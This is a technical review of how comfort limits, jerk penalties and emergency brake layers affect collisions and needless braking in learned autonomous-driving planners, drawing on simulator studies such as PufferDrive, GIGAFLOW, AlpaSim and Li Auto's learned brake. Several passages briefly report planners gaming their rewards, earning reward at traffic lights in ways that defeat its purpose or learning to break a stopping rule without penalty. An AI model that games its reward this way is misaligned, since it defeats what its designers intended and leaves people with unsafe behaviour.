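Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested hard limits in PufferDrive, a simulator that represents traffic from above and starts each scene from traffic that Waymo recorded on the road. The planner drives every vehicle for up to 9.1 seconds, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. A vehicle leaves the scene when it reaches its goal, collides or drives off the road. The researchers trained each version on 80,000 scenes for two billion steps, with simple reward terms such as collisions and reaching the goal. They tested each version on 10,000 other scenes and repeated the whole process with three random seeds.

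They compared six versions, which differ in the actions open to the planner:

- *Classic* picks a forward acceleration and a steering rate from a fixed grid of 7 × 13 options, with no comfort limits.
- *Classic (steer angle)* picks a steering angle instead of a steering rate.
- *Jerk* picks forward and sideways jerk. The simulator caps the resulting acceleration, but some of the available jerks exceed the comfort limits.
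- *Jerk (bounded grid)* offers a smaller, fixed set of jerks that respects the limits.
- *Clipped* uses the Classic grid but moves any forbidden action to the edge of the permitted range.
- *Adaptive* squeezes the whole grid into the permitted range at every step.

The limits are the aggressive and normal profiles of the Occupant's Preference Metric.

The permitted range depends on the car's current speed and acceleration, so the simulator recalculates it at every step. If the jerk limit were 2 m/s³, for example, deceleration could change by at most 0.2 m/s² in a tenth of a second, so a car braking at 1 m/s² could next brake at anything from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s². The range is harder to calculate for steering, because the sideways acceleration at a given steering angle grows with the square of the speed. With a sideways limit of 4 m/s², the tightest permitted turn would have a radius of about 6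 m at 5 m/s and about 56 m at 15 m/s.

Braking and steering also affect each other, since a car that slows down can turn more sharply. The program therefore calculates, for each of 17 steering rates, which forward accelerations would keep the car within every limit. It then finds the largest rectangle that fits inside the region of permitted combinations. The planner can combine any acceleration and steering rate within that rectangle.

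Clipping makes many of the planner's options identical. Suppose the grid offers seven accelerations, from −3 to +3 m/s² in steps of 1, and the permitted range is −1.2 to −0.8 m/s². Clipping turns −3 and −2 into −1.2, leaves −1 alone and turns the other four into −0.8, so only three different actions remain. The adaptive version spreads all seven between −1.2 and −0.8 m/s², and the middle one repeats the previous action.

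| Version | Limits | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Classic (steer angle) | None | 98.79% | 0.49% | 0.27% |
| Jerk | Acceleration only | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk (bounded grid) | Aggressive | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Clipped | Aggressive | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Adaptive | Aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
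| Jerk (bounded grid) | Normal | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
| Clipped | Normal | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Adaptive | Normal | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The limits made the motion smoother. The Classic planners exceeded the aggressive limits during well over a quarter of their driving time, and their worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. The clipped and adaptive planners almost never exceeded the limits, and when they did, it was by a fraction of a percent.

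### Did the limits cost little?

With the limits, the share of vehicles that collide rises from 0.48% to 1.65% under the aggressive profile and to nearly five times the rate without limits under the normal profile. Rothenhäusler and colleagues still conclude that the limits reduce performance only slightly, because the aggressive profile lowers the share of vehicles reaching their goal by less than two percentage points.

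With the adaptive planner under aggressive limits, the share of vehicles that reach their goal is 1.85 percentage points lower than with Classic. Collisions rise by 1.17 points and road departures by 0.46 points, together accounting for almost nine-tenths of the drop. Tightening the limits from aggressive to normal lowers the share by a further 4.16 points, but three-quarters of that drop comes from vehicles that neither collide nor leave the road. They presumably run out of time, since they have nine seconds to reach the goal and cannot accelerate as hard.

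The researchers also write that the constraint "rarely binds", which is hard to reconcile with how the adaptive planner drove. It spent 74% of driving time above the normal limits on acceleration or braking, which they describe as operating at the very edge of the envelope.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limiting braking, because the researchers imposed all the limits together. Without limits, most of the violations were in sideways jerk, which comes from steering, followed by forward jerk and then sideways acceleration. The extra collisions with limits could come from vehicles that couldn't swerve, couldn't brake or needed to do both. Runs with limits on braking alone would separate these possibilities.

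Some of the increase may also come from how hard each version is to learn. The Jerk planner collided more than twice as often as Classic, even though its jerk could exceed the comfort limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that a single jerk command barely changes the car's path, so it is harder to tell during training which commands helped. The adaptive method solves part of this problem, but it isn't clearly safer than clipping, because the planner using it collides slightly less often under the aggressive limits and slightly more often under the normal ones.

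The limits apply even in emergencies. A developer who wants more room for evasive action can choose a looser profile, as the researchers suggest, but it then applies to ordinary driving too. The researchers didn't test a planner that switches to looser limits only when a collision is near. Cserna and colleagues' planner, which keeps harder braking in reserve, shows that such an arrangement is possible. Switching limits this way might recover many of the lost evasions without making ordinary driving rougher.

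The short scenes may exaggerate the conflict. A smooth human driver avoids hard braking by slowing down early, often more than nine seconds before the hazard. A planner that starts a scene with a recorded car's speed and position can't go back and leave a larger gap. A gentle 7.5-second stop from 15 m/s would take up most of the scene.

None of these planners is close to safe enough for the road, either. Even if every vehicle drove for the full 9.1 seconds, a collision rate of 0.48% would mean one collision per vehicle every 32 minutes, and a rate of 1.65% would mean one every nine minutes. A planner that rarely gets into dangerous situations would need to brake its hardest less often, so the tripling may not carry over to better planners.

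### GIGAFLOW's price list for jolts

Developers more often make jolts expensive than impossible. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a planner at Apple in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Up to 150 copies of the same network drove around together in each simulated world, covering 1.6 billion km in total, and the network never saw a recording of a human driver. The reward pays for reaching goals and deducts points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light and several other faults. At each time step, its comfort term deducts

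*w* × (number of breaches)

where a breach is an acceleration above 3 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³, as in the careful-driver reward that Rowe and colleagues took from GIGAFLOW. The weight *w* is a random number between 0 and 0.1, drawn separately for each simulated driver. A driver with *w* near zero doesn't avoid jolts at all. The network receives its own weights as an input, so engineers can change its driving style after training by entering different numbers.

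The penalty per second depends on the length of a time step as well as the weight. GIGAFLOW trains in steps of 0.3 seconds, so a careful driver, with *w* at 0.05, loses about 0.17 points for each second of hard braking. In a simulator with steps of 0.1 seconds, the same weight would deduct 0.5 points per second. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the same comfort term with a maximum weight of 0.0333 instead of 0.1. A developer who cut the time step to a third would make the same change to keep the penalty per second constant.

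GIGAFLOW combines penalties with hard limits, so its results don't isolate the effect of penalties. The car can't brake harder than 5 m/s², and it controls its speed by choosing a forward jerk of −15, −4, 0 or +4 m/s³. It can reach 3 m/s² of braking in 0.75 seconds at −4 m/s³ with no comfort penalty, or in 0.2 seconds at −15 m/s³ with a penalty for the jerk.

In training, up to 10% of the simulated vehicles sometimes brake sharply for no reason and then drive on, and up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles. The network doesn't learn from the experience of these faulty drivers, but it does learn to drive behind them. This should encourage the planner to leave room in case the car ahead brakes without warning.

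*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the GIGAFLOW planner avoided at-fault collisions in 98.4% of nuPlan scenes and met the comfort limits in 96.4%. Both figures were higher than those for PDM-Hybrid (98.1% and 94.8%) and Diffusion-ES (97.7% and 93.4%), the two rivals with published results on both measures. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 of GIGAFLOW's collisions in 1,118 scenes and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that broke traffic signals.

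In long test drives with 50 cautious copies of itself, the planner averaged 3 million km between incidents. Its braking was still capped at 5 m/s², so a moderate cap doesn't have to cause frequent crashes if everyone drives defensively. But the other drivers were all running the same network, so their behaviour was unusually easy to cope with.

These results don't show what the comfort penalty itself achieved, because the planners in the comparison differ in almost every respect. A direct test would vary only *w* and plot collisions against jolts. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran a similar test. They drew 200 random sets of weights, ran the planner through the same scenes with each set, and ranked the weights by how much of the variation in the car's path each one explained. The comfort weight came fourth, and lowering it made the car turn more aggressively. They don't report how many collisions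 each setting caused or prevented.

### Why a penalty can be outbid

A planner that maximises its reward will accept a penalty if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s may have an obstacle 30 m ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at 3.75 m/s² for four seconds. With GIGAFLOW's careful-driver weights and 0.3-second steps, it loses about 0.65 points for braking this hard. Braking at exactly 3 m/s² brings no penalty, but if the obstacle is real, the car hits it at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) and loses 3.67 points.

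With these terms alone, the planner should brake at 3.75 m/s² if the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds 0.65/3.67, or 18%, and at 3 m/s² if the probability is lower. A planner with a hard limit of 3 m/s² brakes at 3 m/s² in both cases and hits the obstacle whenever it is real.

The collision penalty outweighs the comfort penalty when the danger is credible, which is what most people would want. But the size of the collision penalty depends on the planner's own estimate of the danger. If the planner mistakes a shadow on the road for an obstacle with a probability of 90%, it brakes hard. A hard limit would prevent that, however certain the planner is.

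The outcome also depends on weights that nobody has measured against human values. GIGAFLOW draws these weights at random, and some of its simulated drivers lose 0.1 points per breach and only 1.5 points for a collision at 15 m/s. Such a driver loses 1 point for ten steps of hard braking, so braking hard is worthwhile only if a collision is otherwise at least 67% likely. These drivers are useful as reckless traffic in training, but the same network can drive this way on a real road if somebody enters the wrong weights.

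A large enough penalty behaves almost like a limit. In the example, if the penalty for each breach were more than 0.28 points, the planner would never brake harder than 3 m/s², even when it was sure there was an obstacle. Developers can combine a wide hard limit to rule out violent errors with a penalty to discourage rough driving within that limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend this combination, although they tested only the limits.

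Planners also learn to avoid penalties in ways the designers did not foresee. Sisask and colleagues trained planners in the GIGAFLOW style and traced part of the planners' weak benchmark results to reward hacking (earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose) at traffic lights.

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) had a similar braking problem in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*. Their first reward deducted points if the car failed to slow down within a set distance of a red light or a pedestrian crossing. The car then stopped too early. When they shortened the distance, it learned to break the rule without being penalized. They solved this by placing an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line, so the car approached a red light as it would the back of a queue.

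### Measuring collisions and comfort together

Few experiments vary the weight given to comfort and report both collisions and comfort. Braoui and colleagues trained one planner to drive fast and another to drive comfortably on a simulated single-lane road with two sets of traffic lights. The comfort planner's reward subtracts the square of the jerk, so doubling the jerk quadruples the penalty. The penalty is 50 points for a collision and 10 for running a red light.

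Neither planner collided in any of its 25 test drives. The comfort planner was only 2% slower on average, at 4.4 m/s, and kept a gap of 6.4 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 3.0 seconds for the other planner. This is consistent with the idea that a larger gap can make the ride smoother while adding very little travel time. But 25 drives without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11% per drive, so the test couldn't have detected even a large reduction in safety. The researchers also halved the rewards for speed and for a normal following distance when they added the jerk penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the larger gap.

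Their formula deducts 16 points for a jerk of 4 m/s³, more than for running a red light. The car usually has time to slow down gently and avoid both penalties, but if a light changes late, driving through it may earn a higher reward than braking hard.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) give a more informative comparison in *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based Autonomous Motion Planning*, though they studied a robot moving among pedestrians, not a car. They used a diffusion planner, which starts with a random path and removes the randomness in small steps until the path resembles those in its training data.

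Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the planner with rewards. The planner generates a batch of paths, a program scores each one, and training makes the steps that produced the above-average paths more likely. The score can be a pass or fail, based for example on whether the robot came too close to a person. If almost every path in a batch passes, or almost none does, the planner learns little from comparing them. The program therefore makes the test stricter or easier until about half the paths pass.

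The "discomfort rate" is the share of paths whose jerk exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same planner with different rewards:

| Reward | Collision rate | Reached goal | Discomfort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 6.28% | 35% | – |
| Avoiding collisions | 1.46% | 45% | 34.5% |
| Reaching the goal | 1.46% | 50% | 35.0% |
| Low discomfort | 1.91% | 48% | 26.8% |
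| All three, weighted 4 : 5 : 1 | 1.50% | 49% | 31.8% |

Rewarding the planner only for comfort cut collisions by 70%. Lee and colleagues explain that measures such as comfort and collisions depend on one another, so a planner that improves on one usually improves on the rest. The original planner was therefore far from the Pareto frontier, the point at which improving one measure means worsening another, and almost any sensible reward improved it.

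The fine-tuned planners show a modest conflict between safety and comfort. Basing the reward on discomfort instead of collisions lowers the discomfort rate by about a fifth and raises the collision rate by about a third. The combined reward keeps nearly all the gain in safety and some of the gain in comfort, although comfort has only a tenth of the total weight.

A car might face a sharper conflict than this robot, because a person on foot can stop within a step, whereas a car at 15 m/s needs 14 m to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². Each planned path also lasted only 3.2 seconds.

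The same experiments suggest that pass-or-fail scores train a planner better than graded ones. When Lee and colleagues used a graded reward based directly on low jerk, the discomfort rate fell to 27.8%, compared with 26.8% for the pass-or-fail version, and collisions were slightly more frequent. The discomfort rate is itself a pass-or-fail measure, which slightly favors the pass-or-fail reward, but average jerk was also slightly lower with that reward.

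### The brake light on the dashboard

Adding a small amount of human driving data to reinforcement learning could supply the smoothness that rewards leave out. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared planners trained only against copies of themselves with planners also trained to stay close to human examples. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of human driving lowered the at-fault collision rate in simulated traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. Using 10,000 maps and no human data lowered it to 3.2%, so variety in the training scenes reduced collisions far more than human data did. The figures don't measure how smoothly the planners braked.

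Planners that only copy humans can learn the wrong reason for braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the training video shows both the road and the dashboard, the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so a network can predict braking from the light alone, without learning about pedestrians. When this network drives, it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts. A second network that can't see the dashboard has to look for pedestrians, so it drives better even though it has less information.

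They called this causal confusion, because the network treats the light, an effect of braking, as its cause. More recordings from the same camera wouldn't help, since the light would be just as good a clue in all of them.

Real planners rarely have a dashboard light in view, but many receive the car's recent speed and acceleration, which also show whether it was already braking. Suppose a ten-minute recording contains 1,200 half-second steps, and the driver brakes 20 times. A network that always repeats the driver's previous action would be wrong only at the 40 steps where braking starts or ends. It would be right 97% of the time, but would never start to brake if it drove the car itself.

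If the car has been cruising, such a network can rely on that recent motion and keep cruising, so it brakes late or not at all. This fits Hiratsuka and colleagues' finding that most of their planner's frontal collisions happened while its last plan contained no deceleration. For the same reason, a car that is already slowing may keep braking too long after the hazard has gone, and a car that has stopped may stay where it is.

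Open-loop tests barely detect the problem, because the recent motion in the network's input comes from the human driver. When the human starts to brake for a pedestrian, the network continues that deceleration, so it appears to react half a second late even though it never detected her.

Hiding the car's recent motion from the network removes the clue, but the planner needs the car's speed to judge stopping distance and its acceleration to continue smoothly from its current motion. Developers can instead keep these inputs and give extra weight in training to the moments when a driver's behaviour changes, or follow imitation with closed-loop training, where a planner that brakes only when it is already braking hits things and loses points.

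### Better plans that disagree more

Each recording contains only the path that one driver took, although several others would have been just as good. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) smoothly bent and stretched each human path to produce thousands of alternatives for a planner called DriveSTA. They simulated each alternative and scored it with NAVSIM's PDMS formula. About half scored 100 and a third scored zero.

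The planner learned to imitate the best alternatives that passed the tests for collisions, time to collision and comfort. This selection produced 2.61 million target paths for about 96,000 scenes. In 55% of those scenes, at least one alternative outscored the human driver. The human again lost points mainly for progress, so copying these alternatives teaches the planner to hurry a little more than people do.

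Rao and colleagues also trained a version on 129,000 additional simulated scenes. On the harder NAVSIM v2 test, where the images are synthetic and other traffic reacts, the extra scenes improved the planner's safety scores and reduced the agreement between its successive plans:

| Measure (100 is best) | Recorded scenes only | With simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 89.7 | 94.4 |
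| Time to collision | 88.3 | 92.4 |
| History comfort | 97.7 | 95.3 |
| Extended comfort (agreement between plans) | 70.6 | 32.3 |

The planner in *Driving on Registers* lost agreement in much the same way when its developers added simulated training scenes. The same side effect in two different designs suggests that the extra scenes contribute to it. But Rao and colleagues trained each version only once. Agreement also fell only from 70.2 to 67.1 on the first stage of the test, which uses real images, so the synthetic images may be part of the reason.

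Rao and colleagues point out that their training scores each plan separately, so it does not discourage a plan from contradicting the previous one. DriveSTA picks again from 64 candidate paths in each cycle, so it can alternate between braking and driving on when a path for each scores almost the same. Such near ties become more frequent as a planner has more good candidates.

*Drive-JEPA* (2026) describes the same side effect and a simple remedy. Before choosing a path, the planner compares every candidate with the path it chose last time and calculates a comfort score, which is higher when the two are alike. The final score is

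(7 × predicted score + comfort score) / 8

Suppose the car is driving on, and the new predicted scores are 0.90 for driving on and 0.91 for slowing down. Driving on matches the last plan, so its comfort score is 1, while slowing down has 0.6. The totals are then 0.91 and 0.87, so the car continues. Slowing down wins only if its predicted score is higher by more than 0.4/7, or about 0.06. If a child runs into the road, the predicted score for driving on drops sharply and the car brakes at once. This is another penalty that safety can outweigh, but it applies when the planner chooses a path rather than during training.

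In *ComDrive*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a planner to produce paths that are consistent over time. It turns sensor data into a compact three-dimensional description of objects, which a diffusion model uses to generate several such paths. A separate scoring network then picks the most comfortable one. ComDrive was 17% more comfortable than the planner UniAD and had a 25% lower collision rate than SparseDrive. Because these comparisons are with different planners, they don't show that ComDrive improved both measures by that much over any single planner. They do make it unlikely that comfort and safety strictly conflicted in those two designs.

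In closed-loop driving, improving safety can again reduce comfort. Rao and colleagues tested DriveSTA in the HUGSIM simulator, with and without a second stage that adjusts each candidate path before the planner chooses one. In the version trained with simulated scenes, the adjustment improved the scores for collision avoidance and time to collision, but the comfort score fell from 99.6 to 95.0. The adjustment also added 200 milliseconds of computing time, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

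### Learning from choices and takeovers

Rewards and scores need a formula for comfort, and passengers' tolerance for jerk varies too much for any formula to fit everyone. Preference tuning avoids the formula. People compare two possible drives through the same scene, and training adjusts a scoring network until it predicts their choices. A common version assumes that people prefer drive A to drive B with probability

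1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)) / *T*))

where *s* is the network's score for each drive and *T* sets how large a difference in score has to be before the choice becomes predictable. With *T* at 0.05, a lead of 0.05 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.2 to 98%. The planner then learns to produce drives with higher scores.

Rao and colleagues used the same mathematics to train a scoring network on pairs of paths, but a computer picked the better path in each pair using the PDMS formula. This lowered the first-stage planner's score by 0.34 points when they trained on recorded scenes and raised it by 0.26 when they added simulated ones. They trained only once in each setting, so either change could be due to chance. These comparisons also can't teach a planner anything about comfort that the formula leaves out.

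When the driver of a supervised car takes over, developers get a human judgement of the planner's braking without a questionnaire. Pressing the brake suggests that the planner was braking too late, and pressing the accelerator while the car is slowing suggests that the braking was unnecessary. Developers can pair the driver's action with the one the planner was about to take, and train the planner to prefer the driver's.

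However, takeovers are a biased sample. When a nervous driver brakes before the planner does, nobody finds out whether the planner was about to brake anyway. If training treats every such case as missed braking, the planner will learn to brake too early. Needless braking is also often over before the driver can react, so a half-second jab at the brakes may not lead to a takeover. A developer who relied on takeovers alone would record more cases of late braking than of phantom braking, even if both were equally common. Rerunning the scene in a simulator without the takeover would correct part of this bias.

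### Tyres, passengers and the car behind

Training experiments in simulation can show that one change caused another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained all six versions for the same time with the same settings, and results hardly differed between the three random seeds, so the rise in collisions came from the redesigned actions and limits. A road trial could not repeat the same 10,000 scenes with and without a comfort limit.

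Comfort limits may cause fewer extra collisions on a real road than in the simulator. PufferDrive's vehicle model assumes that the tyres never slip, and real brakes take time to build up pressure, so a real car without comfort limits couldn't perform all the last-moment escapes that kept the simulated collision rate at 0.48%. On a wet road, the tyres may limit braking more than the comfort profile does, in which case the profile causes no extra collisions.

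None of these experiments had passengers. The evidence linking jerk limits to how people feel comes from separate experiments, which disagree with one another. The simulators used for reinforcement learning also give the planner a ready-made list of nearby road users instead of camera or radar data. GIGAFLOW adds some noise to what its simulated drivers observe, but it never makes a bridge or a metal sign appear to be a stopped lorry. These experiments can therefore explain needless braking caused by the reward, but not by the sensors.

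The largest omission is a human driver in the car behind. In PufferDrive, that car runs the same network as the car in front and chooses a new action every tenth of a second. At 15 m/s, a person who takes one second longer to react travels another 15 m before braking. Hard braking that the simulated follower handles easily could therefore cause a crash with a human follower, so a simulator where every planner reacts quickly makes hard braking look safer than it is.

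## Tests of emergency brakes added to learned planners

An emergency brake layer can brake when a planner fails to, without any retraining, but it also adds some needless braking. Researchers have tested such layers in simulators, and one carmaker has tested a learned version on customers' cars. Several of these tests measure both missed and needless braking, so they show how much reducing one increases the other.

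### From a camera image to a capped speed

The brake layer in GatedVLA, the contest entry by Hiratsuka and colleagues, uses only the front camera, so it has to estimate distances from a flat image. A detector draws a box around each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and the program assumes that the bottom edge of the box touches a flat road. It then calculates the distance to that edge from the camera's known position and lens.

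The program can't measure speed from a single image, so it fits a straight line to its distance readings from the last second and uses the slope as the closing speed. The fit needs at least six readings, which take half a second to collect. If the detector loses the obstacle, or the distance jumps by more than 4 m, the program starts collecting readings from scratch.

With *d* as the gap and *c* as the closing speed, the stopping formula, with its allowances for standing room and delay, gives a required deceleration of

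*a* = *c*² / (2 × (*d* − 2.5 − 0.4*c*))

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s behind a lorry doing 5 m/s, so *c* is 10 m/s. At a gap of 30 m, contact is three seconds away and the layer stops the planner from speeding up. At 25 m, the required deceleration is 2.7 m/s² and the layer still doesn't brake. At 23 m, the required deceleration passes the trigger of 3 m/s², and the layer brakes at 1.2 times the required value, or about 3.6 m/s².

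The layer caps the planned speed in steps of a tenth of a second. For each step, it calculates how far the car would travel if it slowed steadily to the lorry's speed, and uses either that distance or the planned distance, whichever is shorter. When the danger has passed, it holds the speed for one step and requests a new plan. Without that request, the controller would accelerate towards the obstacle it had just braked for, to catch up with the old plan's points, which are now far ahead.

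### What the AlpaSim score rewards

The team built this layer for NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a contest in which planners drive through simulated copies of recorded scenes. A drive scores zero if the car causes a frontal or side collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 m from the human driver's path. Otherwise, the score is

the smaller of 1 and (distance covered / human's distance) / 0.8

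A car can therefore cover only 80% of the human's distance and still get full marks. If another vehicle hits it from behind, the drive ends but the car keeps the points it has earned, so a car hit after 60% of the distance scores 0.75 and one hit after 80% still gets full marks. The score does not include comfort.

### Fewer frontal collisions, more from behind

Hiratsuka and colleagues ran the same 150 scenes twice without the brake layer and twice with it. Each scene has one outcome per run, and the figures below are averages over each pair of runs.

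| Outcome | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 34 scenes | 11 scenes |
| Struck from behind | 15 | 24 |
| Left the road or strayed from the path | 32.5 | 41 |
| Full score | 66.5 | 71 |
| Mean score | 0.517 | 0.599 |

The layer removed two-thirds of the at-fault collisions, but the number of scenes with a full score rose by only four or five. In the first run, 35 scenes had an at-fault collision without the layer. With it, 11 of these became rear-end strikes, nine got a full score and nine were still at-fault collisions. In four others, avoiding the collision let the drive continue, and the car later left the road or strayed from the path. In the last two, the car didn't get far enough.

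Most of the new rear-end strikes happened in scenes where the car would otherwise have hit something. In the first run with the layer, 25 scenes had a rear-end strike, and 11 of those also had one without the layer. Of the other 14, 11 had been at-fault collisions and two had been perfect drives. The layer also turned three other perfect drives into at-fault collisions.

With rear-end strikes counted the same as at-fault collisions, the layer still reduced the total from 50 scenes to 37 in the first run and from 48 to 33 in the second. The gain in the mean score depends more on how rear-end strikes are penalized. On average, a strike removed only about a third of a scene's points. If it removed all of them, the gain would shrink from 0.082 to about 0.035, based on the published breakdown. The 95% confidence interval for the original gain runs from 0.023 to 0.143, about 0.06 either side, so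 a gain of 0.035 could easily be due to chance.

### Would the driver behind have stopped?

The number of rear-end collisions depends on whether the vehicle behind can brake. Hiratsuka and colleagues don't specify whether the traffic in their tests reacted to the tested car or replayed recorded paths. NVIDIA's statement that a planner's decisions "shape the future scene it must handle" doesn't settle this, because even with replayed traffic, the tested car's own position changes what it sees.

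Following traffic probably didn't react on the track that GatedVLA entered. The best evidence comes from the contest's other track, which used the same simulator and scoring rule. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes the winning entry there and refers to "the replayed following vehicle", so following traffic on that track didn't react.

Shu and colleagues' results show how misleading replayed traffic can be. Their planner often pulled away from rest too early, so they added a rule that held a stationary car in place until the vehicle ahead had moved off. In 76 scenes, the vehicle behind then ran into the held car, because it was following its recorded path and the human driver in the recording had already left. Hardly any real driver would run into a car that had been standing in front of them the whole time. When Shu and colleagues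 let the car creep forward by up to 3.5 m on a clear road, the number of scenes with these collisions fell to 39.

The count of 24 rear-end strikes for GatedVLA is therefore probably too high, but some of them would happen on a real road. If the layer brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s, a driver following at the same speed who reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of almost 20 m to avoid a collision. Simulating followers with human reaction times would give a better estimate of how many of the 24 would happen in real traffic.

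### Why parked cars set off the brake

Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the layer by feeding it camera images from earlier drives and checking when it would have braked. With their first setting, the layer braked at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 drives in which nothing went wrong.

Cars parked along the kerb caused most of these false alarms. The detector draws an upright rectangle around the visible part of each car. When a parked car is viewed at an angle, the rectangle covers both the rear and the side, and the rectangle's bottom corners extend beyond the wheels. Projecting the whole bottom edge onto the road makes the car seem too wide, so it appears to stick out into the lane.

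The team reduced the error by projecting only the middle part of the edge. They also narrowed the corridor in which an object counts as an obstacle and raised the deceleration that triggers braking. In a second comparison, they replayed 41 frontal collisions and 62 clean drives:

| Part of the edge used | Corridor on each side of the path | Trigger | Collisions caught at least 1 s ahead | Clean drives with braking |
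|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 m | 3 m/s² | 36 of 41 | 38 of 62 |
| Middle 70% | 1.45 m | 3 m/s² | 34 | 24 |
| Middle 70% | 1.3 m | 3 m/s² | 32 | 22 |
| Middle 40% | 1.3 m | 2 m/s² | 31 | 23 |
| Middle 40% (deployed) | 1.3 m | 3 m/s² | 29 | 19 |
| Middle 40% | 1.3 m | 4 m/s² | 29 | 17 |

From the first row to the second, the layer brakes in 14 fewer clean drives and misses only two more collisions. The second setting also requires six distance readings instead of four. Most of the improvement adds few missed collisions because it comes from removing mistakes about where objects are. From the second row to the deployed setting, the layer brakes in five fewer clean drives but misses five more collisions, or one more missed collision for each false alarm avoided.

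A trigger of 4 m/s² would have caught as many collisions as the deployed 3 m/s² and disturbed two fewer clean drives. But it would have started braking later and harder. The replay couldn't show whether the car would have stopped in time, because the simulated braking didn't change the recorded motion.

The narrower corridor contributed to collisions when the layer controlled the car. Of the 12 at-fault collisions left in the first run, six involved an obstacle about 2 m to one side that entered the corridor too late or never did. In two others, the distance reading stuck near 4.4 m, perhaps because the car's own bonnet hid the wheels of the vehicle ahead. The team tuned the layer on the same 150 scenes they used to test it, so it may do worse on new ones.

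The deployed setting would brake far too often on a real road. It disturbed 31% of clean drives, and its braking was always 3 m/s² or more. Frontal collisions ended 41 of the 150 simulated drives, but if only one real drive in 10,000 ended that way, the layer would brake needlessly in about 3,000 of those 10,000 drives and have a 71% chance of catching the one collision. That is more than 4,000 disturbed drives per collision caught. The threshold rule wouldn't justify this setting even if a collision were considered as bad as 1,000 needless brakings.

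### Li Auto's learned brake

*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency brake that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto trained from data instead of writing as rules. It is a driver-assistance feature rather than a backup for a learned planner, but it has to solve the same problem. The network uses the recent positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and surrounding road users to estimate, 20 times a second, whether the car should brake.

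The team scored it in simulation on two sets of scenes. The safety score comes from 2,000 recorded accidents:

safety = 100 × average of (1 − impact speed / speed when braking began)

An avoided collision counts as 1 in this average, so a brake that avoided every collision would score 100, and one that always halved the impact speed would score 50. The comfort score comes from 6,000 harmless scenes that might look dangerous:

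comfort = 100 × average of (1 − speed lost / speed when braking began)

A scene in which the brake doesn't activate also counts as 1.

Labelled examples are expensive because people have to judge whether each situation called for braking. Li Auto had about a million labelled windows of driving, cut from 10,000 events, and up to a billion unlabelled windows from its customers' cars. In self-training, a "teacher" network learns from the labelled examples and labels the rest, and a "student" network learns from the teacher's labels. Noisy Student is one variant of this method. Another, meta-feedback, also adjusts the teacher according to how well the student does on the labelled examples.

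| Method (100 million unlabelled windows for the last four) | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's existing rules | 47.51 | 96.23 |
| Labelled examples only | 47.90 | 92.70 |
| Plain self-training | 58.77 | 89.23 |
| Noisy Student | 62.39 | 85.73 |
| Meta-feedback | 62.43 | 81.72 |
| Full method | 67.80 | 97.67 |

Up to the fifth row, every gain in safety comes with a loss of comfort. In the harmless scenes, the existing rules slowed the car by about 4% on average, and the network trained with meta-feedback slowed it by 18%.

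Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the two kinds of data. A fifth of the labelled windows required braking, whereas ordinary driving almost never does. A teacher trained on so many emergencies sometimes predicts danger where there is none, and the student learns the same mistakes. Meta-feedback can make this worse because it depends only on results on labelled examples, which contain little ordinary driving. Annotators also disagreed about exactly when braking became necessary, which made the feedback less reliable.

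The full method makes two main corrections. First, the team trained a network on the labelled data, removed about 70,000 windows that it still misclassified, mostly near the moment of braking, and returned them to the unlabelled pool. Second, if the teacher predicted danger with more than 90% confidence but the time to collision was more than ten seconds, the program discarded the label and penalised the teacher.

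With meta-feedback alone, such contradictions affected only about 22 in every 100,000 unlabelled windows. Discarding the contradictory labels, without any other correction, raised comfort from 81.72 to 96.38 and safety slightly, from 62.43 to 63.30. Much of the needless braking therefore came from training errors that a simple physical check could find, not from a trade-off between comfort and avoiding collisions.

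The comfort score measures speed lost in false activations and ignores jerk. A car that brakes needlessly from 15 to 10 m/s loses a third of a scene's points, whether it decelerates at 2 or 8 m/s². The full method's score of 97.67 could mean that the brake stopped the car completely in 140 of the 6,000 scenes or cut its speed by a quarter in 560 of them. The other road users in these simulations repeat their recorded movements, and neither score counts collisions from behind.

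### Ten million kilometres in shadow mode

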